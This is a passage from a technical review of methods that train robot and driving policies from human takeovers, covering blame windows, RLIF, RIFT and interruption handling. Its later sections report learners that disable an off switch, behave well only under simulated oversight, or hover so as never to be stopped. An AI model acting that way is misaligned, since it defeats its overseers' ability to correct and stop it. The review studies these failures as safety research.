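The window was 15 steps long, or about three metres of driving for the one-tenth-scale car. Spencer and colleagues based this length on how the car plans, not on how fast people react. At every step the car chose among 64 short manoeuvres, each 15 steps long, and carried out only the beginning of the one it chose. A bad state had therefore usually been in its plan for about 15 steps before the car got there, much longer than the human's reaction time. This argument for 15 steps wouldn't apply to a car with a different planner or a fault in its steering.

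On the bend, a 15-step window covers steps 7 to 21, so steps 0 to 6 are labeled good enough even though the bias is already present. Spencer and colleagues prove that, with enough rounds of training, the learner's loss comes close to the lowest that any single policy of its kind could achieve on the collected data, even if the human has only a stop button and demonstrates nothing. But the loss depends on the labels, so a learner could satisfy every constraint and still steer with the bias for the first seven steps.

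In the real-car test, this method produced smoother steering than HG-DAgger but needed more driving, with 1,120 steps in total against 560. It also passed slightly closer to obstacles, at 0.40 metres on average against 0.44, while the human kept 0.68 metres away. The human supervisor was told to intervene as consistently as possible, which favours a fixed window.

Two further tests varied the supervisor. In simulation, the researchers changed how much error a programmed expert tolerated, and the policy learned worse when the expert was very strict or very lenient. A strict expert kept the learner from visiting varied states, and a lenient one gave it too little correction. In a car-racing game, they used an expert that often scored similar-looking states very differently. Expert Intervention Learning and HG-DAgger both learned quickly at first, then stopped improving, because the expert's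 inconsistent scores had caused some good states to be labelled bad and some bad ones good. Human supervisors may cause the same problem, since the timing of Mole and colleagues' drivers varied widely between trials.

### Rewriting the last steps, or leaving them out

Backtracking replaces the robot's last actions with estimates of what it should have done. Bi, Dhiman and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Interventions Using Hierarchical Policies for Safe Learning*, assume that the human responds to danger seen an unknown number of steps earlier. Their algorithm keeps the last M steps in a queue. When the human takes over, it works through the queue as follows:

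1. It takes the robot's action M steps ago and assumes that this was still correct.
2. It takes the human's first action after the takeover.
3. It fills in the steps between with a gradual blend of the two.
4. It adds the rewritten steps, along with the human's recovery, to the training data.

Suppose the bend needs 10 degrees of steering, the biased policy steers only 8, and the driver turns the wheel to 16 degrees at the takeover to bring the car back. With M at 30, the queue begins eight steps before the fault, where 10 degrees was correct. A straight-line blend gives 11.6 degrees at step 0 and 13 degrees at step 7. These labels correct the understeer but steer too far at the start, because they include part of a recovery that the car didn't need yet. With M at 5, the blend starts from the faulty 8 degrees at step 17. The learner gets no correction for steps 0 to 16, although the algorithm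 at least leaves those steps out of the new data.

Bi and colleagues don't report what value of M they used. They tested the method in a simulated town with 80 other vehicles, recording four steps a second. In one sequence of seven images, the car is already out of its lane in the first, but the human takes over only in the fourth. They compared Backtracking with behaviour cloning on all the data and with a method that, like HG-DAgger, used only the human's interventions. Backtracking let the car drive longer and farther before it needed help, though they show this only as curves.

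The best results came from combining this method with a two-part policy, in which one part chooses where the car should be a few steps later and the other steers it there. The reasoning is that a late takeover spoils the actions just before it, but the car usually ends up in the right place soon afterwards, so a target slightly in the future depends less on the human's reaction time. Of the five distances tested, from 1 to 15 steps ahead, 5 steps (1.25 seconds) worked best.

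Sirius, a system for training robot arms while they work, leaves the window out of training altogether. Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2023), in *Robot Learning on the Job*, divide the data into four classes: human demonstrations, human interventions, ordinary robot steps and the robot's steps just before an intervention. Each step in class *c* gets the weight

w(*c*) = P\*(*c*) / P(*c*)

where P(*c*) is the share of the data in that class and P\*(*c*) is the share that the researchers want it to have. They give interventions half of the total, set the pre-takeover class to zero and leave the share of demonstrations unchanged. Ordinary robot steps make up the rest. Imagine data with 20 percent demonstrations, 10 percent interventions, 5 percent pre-takeover steps and 65 percent ordinary robot steps. Each intervention step then counts five times, each demonstration step once, and each ordinary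 robot step 0.46 times.

The window was again 15 steps, but this time its length was based on the operator's reaction time. Liu and colleagues observed that their operator took about two seconds to respond, and the robot made about 15 moves in that time. In a log with ten steps a second, two seconds would be 20 steps, which would include all but the first two faulty steps on the bend.

The researchers tested Sirius on two simulated tasks and two real ones, such as fitting gears onto shafts and putting a coffee pod into a drawer. They compared it with Mandlekar and colleagues' method, behaviour cloning and a form of reinforcement learning from recorded data. After three rounds, Sirius had the highest success rate on all four tasks, and the researchers reported gains over the best earlier methods of 8 percent in simulation and 27 percent on the real robot. In simulation, treating the pre-takeover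 steps as ordinary robot steps lowered the success rate, which is direct evidence that the window helped. The evidence from the real robot is weaker because each method had only one training run and 32 attempts. Only one operator supervised each task, so the experiments did not test whether the same window would suit a slower operator.

| Method | Window | Treatment of steps in the window | Treatment of earlier robot steps |
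|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | None | Not applicable | Ignores them |
| Expert Intervention Learning | 15 steps | Penalizes them | Marks them good enough |
| Backtracking | M steps | Rewrites the actions | Ignores them |
| Sirius | 15 steps | Ignores them | Copies them at reduced weight |

The harm from a badly chosen window depends on the method. If the window is too long, Expert Intervention Learning penalizes good actions, while Sirius only discards some useful data. If it is too short, Expert Intervention Learning treats faulty steps as acceptable, and Sirius trains the policy to imitate them.

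### How many steps a fixed window gets wrong

Suppose a takeover comes L steps after the fault began, and the learner blames a window of the last W steps before the takeover. A window shorter than the lag misses L − W faulty steps, while a longer one includes W − L steps from before the fault. On the bend, where the lag is 22 steps, a 5-step window covers 5 faulty steps and misses 17. A 30-step window covers all 22 but also includes 8 steps from before the fault.

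The lag grows as faults become milder, so the same window does worse on other faults. The table uses the average lags for the most severe and the mildest faults in the earlier lag table (11 and 48 steps), along with the 22 steps on the bend.

| Lag | 5-step window | 15-step window | 30-step window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 steps | Misses 6 | Blames 4 innocent | Blames 19 innocent |
| 22 steps | Misses 17 | Misses 7 | Blames 8 innocent |
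| 48 steps | Misses 43 | Misses 33 | Misses 18 |

The number of wrong labels is the difference between L and W, so over many takeovers, a fixed window produces the fewest wrong labels when it equals the median lag. If the three lags in the table were equally common, the best window would be 22 steps. For every three takeovers, it would wrongly blame 11 steps and miss 26 of the 81 faulty ones.

An engineer may prefer to wrongly blame some steps rather than miss faulty ones. If missing a faulty step does *k* times as much harm as wrongly blaming a good one, the best window is just long enough to cover the lag in a fraction *k*/(*k* + 1) of takeovers. When *k* is 4, the window equals the 80th percentile of the lags, so it covers the whole fault in four takeovers out of five.

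These counts don't show that some wrong labels do more harm than others. The 8 innocent steps on the bend show a car driving normally in the middle of its lane. Thousands of similar steps from uninterrupted drives are labeled "good enough", so a learner that averages over all its data will probably recover from a few wrong labels. The 18 missed steps of the mild fault are more harmful because the error is systematic. Whenever this fault occurs with the same lag, its first 18 steps fall outside the window and are labeled "good enough", so more data of the same kind won't correct the error.

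### Precautionary takeovers and the same labels

If the driver takes over before the bias sets in, every step before the takeover is good, so the window blames only good steps, whether it covers 5 or 30. Expert Intervention Learning penalizes 15 steps of good driving. Backtracking blends good actions with whatever the driver did next, such as braking. Sirius loses 15 good steps and gives extra weight to the driver's actions as though they were a recovery. HG-DAgger blames no steps, but it also treats the driver's actions as the right response.

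A precautionary takeover counts as having a lag of zero. If more than half of all takeovers are precautionary, the median lag is also zero, so the window with the fewest wrong labels has zero length. This could easily happen on ordinary roads, where planned manoeuvres made up 60 percent of the takeovers that Wang and Zhou collected. Suppose that 60 percent of takeovers are precautionary and that missing a faulty step is four times as harmful as blaming an innocent one. The best window is then the 80th percentile of all lags, which is the median lag of the takeovers that followed a fault. But in the 60 percent of takeovers that are precautionary, every step in that window is wrongly blamed.

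Some of these errors are also systematic. If a driver always takes over before a certain motorway exit because the system cannot leave the motorway, the window always covers the approach to that exit. A learner that penalizes those steps may learn to avoid the approach, even though the car was driving correctly. Removing takeovers for planned manoeuvres from the training data would help more than adjusting the length of the window.

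### When a fixed window is good enough

A fixed window works well when lags are similar and most takeovers follow a fault. In Mole and colleagues' simulator, about two-thirds of takeovers after the most severe fault in the table came 7 to 14 steps after it began, so an 11-step window would be wrong by at most four steps in those cases. For the mildest fault, the range was 38 to 58 steps, so a 48-step window would be wrong by at most ten. Each window could be adequate for its own kind of fault, but the 11-step window would miss 37 steps of the average mild fault.

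The experiments with Expert Intervention Learning and Sirius came fairly close to these conditions. The first used a supervisor who tried to be consistent on a short stretch of track, and the second had a single operator for each task. A long-running system with several supervisors and a mixture of sudden and gradual faults does not meet them. Zhu and colleagues found that windows of 5 and 30 steps both performed badly when takeovers came late. Even a constant delay can cause trouble if the learner doesn't allow for it. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* reports that adding such a delay made takeovers less informative, because it was harder to tell which steps had led to them.

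If a developer has measured its supervisors' lags and the spread is small compared with the median, a fixed window is probably adequate. If the spread is large, ignoring the uncertain steps, as Sirius does, is safer than penalizing them.

### Dividing the recording by who held control

A more recent method, from Fang, Huang and colleagues' *Hierarchical Advantage Weighting for Online RL Fine-Tuning of VLAs* (2026), leaves the steps before a takeover unlabelled. It trains robot policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Each attempt ends with a single result, success or failure. If a human stepped in, applying that result to every step would reward the mistakes that led to the takeover when the attempt succeeded, and penalize the human's corrections when it failed.

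Their method, HABC, therefore divides each attempt by who held control:

- If the robot worked alone throughout, all its steps get the final result as their label.
- If a human intervened, only the robot's steps after the last intervention get the result.
- The robot's earlier steps get no label.
- The learner imitates the human's steps but never labels them with the result.

The labels train an estimate of *p*, the chance of success from each state. A second estimate, trained only on successful data, predicts how many steps remain. From these, the learner calculates two advantages for each step. The viability advantage, A<sub>v</sub>, is the change in the log-odds of success. The efficiency advantage, A<sub>e</sub>, is the fall in the predicted number of remaining steps, minus one for the step just taken. If the prediction falls from 40 to 39, A<sub>e</sub> is zero, and if it falls to 37,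 A<sub>e</sub> is 2. The robot's steps in successful attempts then get the weight

*g* = 1 + tanh((1 − *p*)A<sub>v</sub> + *p*A<sub>e</sub>)

before a final rescaling, while its steps in failed attempts get zero. When success is doubtful, the weight depends mainly on whether a step made success more likely. When success is nearly certain, it depends mainly on speed.

The researchers tested HABC on a real two-armed robot with three tasks: putting a marker in a soft pouch and zipping it, opening a paper bag and putting a bottle in it, and filling a drawstring bag with snacks. Each task started with 200 human demonstrations, followed by three rounds of 100 attempts by the robot. The operator took over in about half of the failing attempts. The researchers then ran each trained policy 50 times.

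| Task | Success after demonstrations only | HABC after the first phase | Best HABC policy after more rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pencil pouch | 36% | 60% | 92% |
| Paper bag | 44% | 78% | 88% |
| Snack bag | 12% | 22% | 38% |

After the first phase, HABC had the highest success rate of the five methods compared. A method based on HG-DAgger, trained half on demonstrations and half on interventions, did worse than its starting policy on two of the three tasks. Fang and colleagues attribute this to too much training on the unusual states in which humans intervene.

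Some of HABC's gains are less certain than others. On the snack bag, the first phase raised successes from 6 to 11 out of 50, which could be chance. The figures in the last column come from the best of several policies, after more training than the competing methods received, so they don't show how much better HABC is for the same amount of data.

The experiments also don't isolate the effect of dividing attempts by who held control. The closest comparison is between a simplified HABC, which uses only the chance of success, and a method that keeps or discards each robot step according to a single estimate of value. The simplified HABC did better, but the two methods both label and weight steps differently. The division may also have affected few labels. Fang and colleagues describe the operator taking over and completing the task. When this happens, no robot steps follow the intervention,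 so the attempt's outcome isn't used to label any steps.

Suppose the driver on the bend hands back control at step 60 and the car finishes the route safely. HABC labels the steps from 60 onwards as part of a success. It leaves steps 0 to 21 unlabelled, so the length of the lag doesn't affect the labels. A precautionary takeover doesn't lead it to label good driving as bad either, but it does reduce the amount of labelled data. If the driver takes over for an exit near the end of an hour's drive, nearly the whole hour goes unlabelled. The method also needs a reliable record of who was in control, because an error would cause the wrong steps to be labelled.

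The learner can still identify an unlabelled step as bad if labelled attempts included similar states. In one attempt at the pencil pouch task, the estimated chance of success dropped sharply when the robot failed to grasp the pouch, and rose again as the human restored the grasp. Neither change required blaming a fixed stretch before the takeover. But every step in a labelled stretch gets the same label, so the good steps in a failed attempt are labelled as failures too. The learner has to infer from many attempts which steps mattered.

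## Penalising the takeover and letting reinforcement learning spread the blame

HABC learns from whether each attempt succeeded. A learner can also be given no information about the task, with the takeover as its only reward signal. It then has to learn from many takeovers which earlier actions tend to lead to one.

In *RLIF* (reinforcement learning from intervention feedback), Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023) give a reward of −1 for the robot's last step before each takeover and 0 for every other step. They reason that people often find it easier to spot a mistake than to correct it well, so the learner should try to avoid the situations that lead to takeovers instead of just copying the recovery.

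### How the penalty reaches earlier steps

The learner estimates the expected reward for each action, Q(*s*, *a*), and improves the estimate with the Bellman update:

Q(*s*<sub>t</sub>, *a*<sub>t</sub>) ← *r*<sub>t</sub> + γQ(*s*<sub>t+1</sub>, *a*<sub>t+1</sub>)

Here *r*<sub>t</sub> is the reward at step *t*, and *a*<sub>t+1</sub> is the action the learner's own policy would choose next. In practice, each update moves the estimate only part of the way to the new value.

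On the bend, the update for the last step before the takeover records the −1. The update for the step before that records γ times as much, and so on back through the drive. The table shows how much of the penalty eventually reaches each step, counting from the takeover at step 22. (RLIF attaches the penalty one step earlier, which makes each figure slightly larger.)

| Step | Steps before the takeover | Penalty when γ = 0.99 | Penalty when γ = 0.9 |
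|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 10 | −0.90 | −0.35 |
| 0 (fault onset) | 22 | −0.80 | −0.10 |
| −8 (before the fault) | 30 | −0.74 | −0.04 |
| −78 (long before the fault) | 100 | −0.37 | Almost 0 |

Luo and colleagues set γ to 0.99. If a mild fault starts 48 steps before the takeover, its onset then receives a penalty of −0.62. With γ at 0.9, the penalty would be only −0.006, which would barely affect learning. Discounting also rewards actions that delay an unavoidable takeover, even if they do nothing to fix the fault. When γ is 0.9, a ten-step delay cuts the penalty by 65 percent.

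### Why the blame lies in the advantage

With a discount factor of 0.99, the onset receives a substantial penalty, but step −8 receives nearly as much, even though the car was driving well at that point. The figures in the table are returns, meaning the sum of the discounted rewards that followed each step in one drive, so they include later rewards whether or not the action at that step contributed to them.

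The advantage makes the distinction. Suppose the car's policy is inconsistent: on half its drives it steers correctly through the bend, and on the other half it starts to understeer at step 0 and continues until the driver takes over at step 22. Suppose also that the driver never takes over otherwise. With γ at 0.99, the values are:

| Step | Action | Q | V | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −8 | Hold the lane | −0.37 | −0.37 | 0 |
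| 0 | Steer correctly | 0 | −0.40 | +0.40 |
| 0 | Understeer | −0.80 | −0.40 | −0.40 |
| 10 | Continue to understeer | −0.89 | −0.89 | 0 |

At step −8, the car has an even chance of a takeover whatever it does, so the state has a low value but the action has an advantage of zero. At step 0, the two actions lead to different outcomes, so understeering gets the blame. At step 10, the car is steering badly, but the advantage is zero again because the policy in this example never corrects itself once it has begun to understeer, so nothing it does at that step changes the outcome. If it sometimes did correct itself, continuing to understeer would have a negative advantage too.

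In *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023) use a similar example, in which the first action alone decides whether the learner reaches the reward. They explain that delayed and noisy feedback makes it hard to tell such decisive actions from lucky or unlucky ones.

One recording is not enough to calculate an advantage. In a drive that ends in a takeover, the return is −0.74 at step −8 and −0.80 at step 0, but this difference alone doesn't show that the action at step 0 was worse. The learner also needs drives that pass through the same states without ending in a takeover. If the car always understeers on this bend, no such drives exist, so the car must sometimes try something else. The human's steps provide some contrast, but only from step 22 onwards.

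The number of drives needed depends on how much a single action changes the chance of a takeover. Suppose one extra step of understeering raises that chance from 50 to 52 percent. To estimate the difference with a standard error of one percentage point, the learner would need about 5,000 examples of each action. A neural network can manage with fewer because it pools evidence from similar states, but it may also pool the start of a slow drift with normal driving, since the two look almost the same.

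### Eligibility traces

The Bellman update moves the penalty back one step at a time, while an eligibility trace spreads it over many steps at once. The trace is a running record of recent actions, each with a weight that shrinks by a factor λ at every step. When feedback arrives, the learner applies it to each recorded action in proportion to its weight.

MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, used traces to train a small wheeled robot from a person's praise and criticism. Their method, COACH, makes two calculations at every step:

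*e* ← λ*e* + ∇log π(*a*<sub>t−d</sub> | *s*<sub>t−d</sub>)

θ ← θ + α*fe*

The first formula adds an action to the trace *e*. The term with ∇ gives the direction to change the policy's adjustable numbers, θ, to make that action more likely. The second applies the feedback *f*, and α sets the size of the change. The delay *d* makes the trace skip the most recent steps, because people usually give feedback 0.2 to 0.8 seconds after the event they have in mind.

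The right delay depends on the trainer and the task. COACH worked with a delay of six steps, or 0.2 seconds. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) reports success with a delay of one step, which lasted just over a second. With *d* at 6 and λ at 0.9, a learner on the bend that treated the takeover as feedback of −1 would put the full blame on step 15 and about a fifth as much on step 0. Steps 16 to 21 would get none, although the car was understeering throughout.

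A trace has no sharp cutoff, unlike a fixed window, but on any single drive it still assigns blame to steps that didn't cause the takeover. Over many drives, this blame cancels out where the choice of action made no difference. Suppose the car can approach the bend slightly to the left or slightly to the right, and takeovers are equally common after both. The learner discourages whichever approach it chose on each drive, and discourages the rarer one more strongly. These adjustments cancel on average, but they add noise until there are enough drives to average over.

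*Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) proves that a learner of this kind settles on a stable policy if the human's feedback equals the advantage. The proof relies on later advantages averaging zero whatever the learner did earlier, so spreading them back to earlier actions adds no bias. Takeover penalties don't average zero, because they are never positive.

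Ordinary feedback does seem to resemble an advantage. MacGlashan and colleagues asked people to train a virtual dog by rating each of its moves from −50 to 50. Everyone eventually saw the dog start along the same mediocre route. That first move got an average rating of 10 among people whose dog had previously behaved badly, and −18 among people whose dog had already been taking the mediocre route. People were judging the move against what they had come to expect.

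If supervisors judge a car the same way, they will become stricter as it improves. Zhu and colleagues assumed the opposite, that growing trust makes people more tolerant. The dog experiment doesn't show which is right, because rating every move is very different from deciding when to grab a wheel. Either way, the same driving could be penalised in one month but not in another.

### How well the takeover works as a reward

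Luo and colleagues tested RLIF with simulated supervisors before trying it with a human. The supervisor combined an expert that took control with a separate rule for when to do so. At each step, if the value of the robot's action fell below the value of the expert's by more than a set margin, the supervisor took over with a probability of about 95 percent. For comparison, other supervisors took over at random.

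The table shows results for the weakest expert on each task. A score of 100 means complete success on the pen task and performance equal to a good reference policy's on the other two.

| Task | Expert's own score | HG-DAgger | RLIF, random takeovers | RLIF, judged takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a pen with a robot hand | About 10 | 29 | 28 | 64 |
| Walking on two legs | About 20 | 12 | 19 | 103 |
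| Hopping on one leg | About 15 | 25 | 75 | 108 |

With judged takeovers, RLIF far outperformed the experts correcting it. HG-DAgger could not do this reliably because it copies the expert's actions. But the comparison favours RLIF, because these supervisors performed the tasks poorly but had excellent judgement about when to take over. When Luo and colleagues kept the weakest expert on the walking task but replaced the judge with worse ones, the score fell from 103 to 67 and then to 34.

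The judge also compared actions one step at a time and usually intervened at the first bad one. These experiments therefore show that RLIF can learn from well-timed takeovers, but they don't show that it can cope with a lag of 22 steps.

In the test with a human, which is closer to real supervision, an operator watched a robot arm and took control by touching a 3D mouse. After six rounds of training, which took 20 minutes, the arm could fit a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres, succeeding in all 20 test attempts. It learned to unfold a cloth in seven rounds, with 95 percent success. Each attempt lasted at most 50 steps, or five seconds. That is barely longer than the average lag for a mild steering fault, so the operator's takeovers can't have come very long after the mistakes that prompted them.

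### Why avoiding takeovers can leave the task undone

RLIF assumes that a policy with few takeovers is a good policy. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, by Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, examines when this is true. In its setup, the supervisor can only trigger an emergency stop, which ends the attempt.

They describe a policy by how often it visits each combination of state and action. Let *d*(*s*, *a*) be the share of its time that a policy spends in state *s* taking action *a*, with later steps discounted, and let φ(*s*, *a*) be the chance that the supervisor intervenes there. The intervention rate is then

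I(*d*) = Σ *d*(*s*, *a*) φ(*s*, *a*)

where the sum covers all combinations. Suppose a car spends 2 percent of its time too close to the vehicle ahead, where the supervisor intervenes on one step in ten, and that she never intervenes elsewhere. The rate is 0.002, or two interventions per thousand steps. If the car spends half as much time too close, the rate also halves, because the formula is linear in *d*.

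The possible values of *d* across all policies form a polytope, a flat-sided solid in many dimensions. A linear function such as the intervention rate reaches its minimum over this solid at a corner, along an edge or across a whole side. Every policy whose *d* lies there has the lowest possible intervention rate.

The size of that region depends on the supervisor. If she intervenes whenever the robot departs from the single best action, only the best policy avoids intervention. If she objects to just one action in one state, a huge variety of policies avoid it, many of them useless. Pronovost and colleagues measure how informative a supervisor is by the largest difference in true task reward between two policies in the region. They also prove that whenever the region contains policies with different patterns of visits, any general rule for picking one policy from it will fail to pick the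 best one for some task.

One demonstration of the problem uses Lunar Lander, a simple simulation in which a spacecraft must land gently on a pad. The supervisor stopped the craft when it descended too fast near the ground. The RLIF policies learned to stay away from the ground to avoid being stopped, so they never landed, though they would get a perfect score if judged by the number of interventions. In another simulation, of a running animal, an RLIF policy bounced up and down while moving forward slowly.

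The same analysis explains how avoiding interventions can, in principle, correct a fault from its first step. Suppose a car's understeering leads to states where an intervention is unavoidable. Then no policy in the region of contact can understeer, and the learner has to stop understeering at step 0, even if the supervisor never intervenes at the moment it begins. With enough data and an accurate estimate of value, the lag between the fault and the intervention would not matter here.

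### Staying close to a prior policy

Pronovost and colleagues' remedy is residual intervention fine-tuning, or RIFT. It starts from a prior policy, π<sub>0</sub>, usually trained to imitate demonstrations, and penalizes the learner for departing from it. The objective adds up the following quantity over all steps, with the usual discounting:

−φ(*s*, *a*) − ω KL(π(*s*) ‖ π<sub>0</sub>(*s*))

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much the new policy's action probabilities differ from the prior's. The weight ω is small (0.001 for Lunar Lander).

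When actions are discrete, always taking one that the prior takes half the time gives a divergence of 0.7, and always taking one that the prior takes once in a thousand times gives 6.9. Multiplied by ω, the second becomes a penalty of about 0.007 a step. Over a long run with γ at 0.99, this adds up to 0.69, not far short of the penalty for a takeover. A lander that hovers indefinitely, when its prior would almost always descend, would therefore be penalised at every step. A gentle landing also avoids a takeover, and its penalty is much smaller.

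Training repeats three steps:

1. Run the current policy until the attempt finishes or the supervisor stops it.
2. Give the last step a reward of −1 if the supervisor stopped it, and give all other steps 0.
3. Update the policy with these rewards and the penalty for departing from the prior.

The policy with the best score on this objective provably has a lower intervention rate than the prior, unless the prior's rate was already the lowest possible. RLIF lacks this guarantee because it rewards varied actions instead of closeness to a prior, and giving variety too much weight can raise the intervention rate.

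RIFT needs a prior that contains useful information about the task. To test this, the researchers trained a policy only to avoid interventions and used it as the prior. It landed successfully nearly half the time, but RIFT hardly improved it because the prior and the supervisor conveyed the same information. Even with a good prior, some RIFT policies still crashed into the ground when the supervisor objected only to the craft's horizontal movement.

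### Late, missed and unnecessary stops

The formula for the intervention rate assumes that the supervisor responds to the current state and action, but a person with a lag responds partly to earlier ones. Pronovost and colleagues tested the effect of this lag in Lunar Lander by making every stop a fixed number of steps after the craft first met the supervisor's criterion. If an attempt ended during the delay, the stop came on the attempt's last step.

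| Delay in steps | RLIF success rate | RIFT success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | 0.99 |
| 8 | 0.27 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| 32 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 64 | 0.02 | 0.99 |

RLIF's figures have margins of error of up to 0.27, so the apparent recovery at 20 steps could be noise, but the collapse at 32 is clear. It probably happened because the learner couldn't tell which of the many earlier steps had caused the stop. The craft might even have been flying well again when the stop came, in which case the final penalty fell on a good state. Discounting doesn't explain the collapse, because with γ at 0.99 a penalty loses only about a quarter of its size over 32 steps.

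RIFT's results are impressive, but they don't show that it located the fault. Both learners began as a copy of the prior, and only RIFT's training encouraged it to stay close to that prior. A learner that keeps most of its earlier skill can do well even if its penalties are badly placed. The delay was also the same every time, whereas the delays of Mole and colleagues' drivers varied.

The researchers then made the supervisor unreliable. In some runs she stopped the craft for no reason, and in others she overlooked steps that met her criterion.

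| Supervisor's errors | RLIF success rate | RIFT success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 0.99 |
| An unnecessary stop in 80% of attempts | 0.47 | 0.92 |
| An unnecessary stop in 99% of attempts | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Overlooks 80% of bad steps | 0.31 | 0.99 |
| Overlooks 99% of bad steps | 0.20 | 0.95 |

The two kinds of error rate are on different scales, because the rates for unnecessary stops apply to a whole attempt of typical length, while those for overlooked faults apply to each step. A supervisor who overlooks 80 percent of bad steps has 22 chances to catch a fault that lasts 22 steps, so she catches it more than 99 percent of the time, only a little late. If she overlooks 99 percent of bad steps, she misses about four such faults in five, so RIFT's 0.95 in the last row is the main evidence that it tolerates missed faults.

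The simulated misses were also independent of one another. A real driver who misses one slow drift may well miss the next. If nobody ever intervenes in a certain kind of fault, the learner gets no penalty for it.

If a supervisor overlooks 80 percent of bad steps, the average penalty for a bad step shrinks from −1 to −0.2, but bad steps still score worse than good ones. An unnecessary stop, by contrast, penalises a good step and also hides everything that would have followed. If a driver always takes over before a certain motorway exit, the log contains no example of the car handling that exit alone, so training can neither reveal whether the car would have coped nor give it practice if it wouldn't have. If the driver keeps driving manually after the takeover, the log only records how she handles the exit.

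Pronovost and colleagues also tried a supervisor who, like a driver with strict personal preferences, objected to some of what a perfect pilot would do. RIFT's policies landed in new ways, approaching the pad more slowly than either the expert or the prior and sometimes circling back for a second attempt. The learner had adapted to objections unrelated to any fault. The change was harmless here, but an unusually slow approach might cause harm on a motorway.

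The supervisors in all these tests were programs, with criteria taken from an optimal policy or simple physical rules. Training took 2.5 million steps, which would be almost 70 hours of continuous supervision at ten steps a second. The researchers leave tests with human supervisors for future work.

### Ending an episode and cutting it short

After a takeover, the learner has to decide what value to give the future. It can treat the takeover as the end of the task, so that nothing after it counts, or as an interruption to the recording, so that the future keeps its estimated value. The Bellman update then aims for one of two figures:

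- if the task has ended: *r*
- if only the recording has stopped: *r* + γV(*s*′)

Here *s*′ is the state at the takeover. Suppose the car expects a future reward of 50 from that state, γ is 0.99 and the takeover penalty is −1. The first figure is then −1, and the second is −1 + 0.99 × 50 = 48.5. Treating the takeover as the end therefore makes the effective penalty about fifty times as large as the designer intended.

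Pronovost and colleagues saw this in Lunar Lander. They removed the penalty for stops, so the learner had no reason to depart from its prior, but still treated every stop as the end of the task. The policy learned to avoid stops anyway, and its success rate collapsed. They therefore recommend treating a stop as a cut in the recording, not as the end of the task. The damage from an unnecessary stop is then limited to the −1 penalty.

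*ReIL* (Parnichkun, Dailey and Yamashita, 2022) recommends the opposite for a different situation, in which robots received a reward for the task itself and a human drove them for a while after each takeover. A good driver collects a lot of reward. If the learner credits that reward to the actions that led to the takeover, it may learn to make mistakes that provoke a correction. *ReIL* prevents this by ending the reward calculation at the takeover.

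They also require the penalty to be lower than the worst discounted total reward the robot could collect by continuing. If the worst reward is −1 a step and γ is 0.99, that total is −100. With a takeover penalty of −1, a robot in difficulty would do better to provoke a takeover than to continue.

Ending the task at a takeover can sometimes replace the penalty. Parnichkun and colleagues describe an earlier system, *Learning to Drive in a Day*, that rewarded a real car for the distance it covered before the safety driver intervened. It learned to keep its lane in 30 minutes. A takeover reduced the reward only by preventing the car from covering more distance. This suits a task where every takeover follows a fault, but the car would lose just as much reward if the driver took over early for a motorway exit.

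### Learners that ignore interruptions

When takeovers are precautionary, it may be better for the learner to ignore them. Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, ask which learners can do this. They imagine a robot that gets a reward of 1 for carrying in a box from outside a warehouse and 0.6 for sorting boxes inside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a human shuts the robot down and carries it inside. Outdoor trips therefore earn only 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors, although its owner considers the outdoor job more important.

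Whether the interruptions bias the robot depends on the next action in its Bellman update. Orseau and Armstrong compare three learners:

| Learner | Next action in the update | Biased by interruptions? |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | The best available action | No |
| Sarsa | The action that actually came next | Yes |
| Safe Sarsa | An action drawn from the learner's own policy | No |

When a human overrides the robot, Sarsa includes the human's choice in its estimate and so learns the value of being interrupted. The other two learn the value of continuing uninterrupted. The proofs require the learner to try every action in every state repeatedly, so the human can't interrupt every time, at least early in training. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether methods that search directly for a good policy can have the same property.

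That result applies to rewards that come from the task, so it doesn't protect RLIF from bias. Because RLIF puts the interruption into the reward, even Q-learning would learn to avoid interruptions. This is useful when the interruption follows a fault, but it also gives the learner an incentive to avoid the supervisor.

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) tested how far learners go to avoid interference. In one small simulation, a supervisor could stop the learner from reaching its goal unless the learner first disabled an off switch. Q-learning and a version of Safe Sarsa did not disable the switch. Ordinary Sarsa did, and so did an evolutionary method that tries whole policies and keeps those with the highest total reward.

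In another test, a supervisor simulated the learner's behaviour before letting it do a real task. The evolutionary method learned to behave well in the simulation but exploit a flaw in the reward during the real task. Q-learning earned less reward, but its fault was easy to see because it tried to exploit the flaw in both, and the supervisor kept catching it.

Ignoring interference has its own drawback. In a third world, the learner could drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its actions became random. The two learners that had left the off switch alone drank the whisky because they also ignored the randomness that followed, while the two that had disabled the switch avoided the whisky. Langlois and Everitt point out that one learner could get both cases right if its designer specified which kinds of interference to treat as part of the task. For takeovers, the designer would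 have to separate those that followed a fault from those that didn't, and a plain log doesn't record that difference.

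## Modelling when people decide to step in

A learner can also start from a model of the supervisor that describes, for example, how slowly she reacts or how much error she tolerates. The timing of a takeover is then evidence about which earlier steps she objected to, and the steps she let pass may be evidence too.

### Spreading a signal over a range of delays

Reaction time is the easiest thing to model. COACH allows for it by skipping a fixed number of steps, but people's delays vary. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) used a probability distribution of delays. Its method, TAMER, lets a person train a program by pressing one key to approve and another to disapprove. TAMER learns to predict the person's signal for each action in each state, and the program picks the action with the best predicted signal.

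In the game Tetris, each action lasted more than a second, so people could judge one before the next began. In Mountain Car, where a simulated car rocks back and forth to climb out of a valley, a new action came about every 0.15 seconds. Knox and Stone assume that each key press is aimed at one earlier action, and they divide the credit among the candidates. A step that began *b* seconds before the key press and ended *e* seconds before it gets the credit

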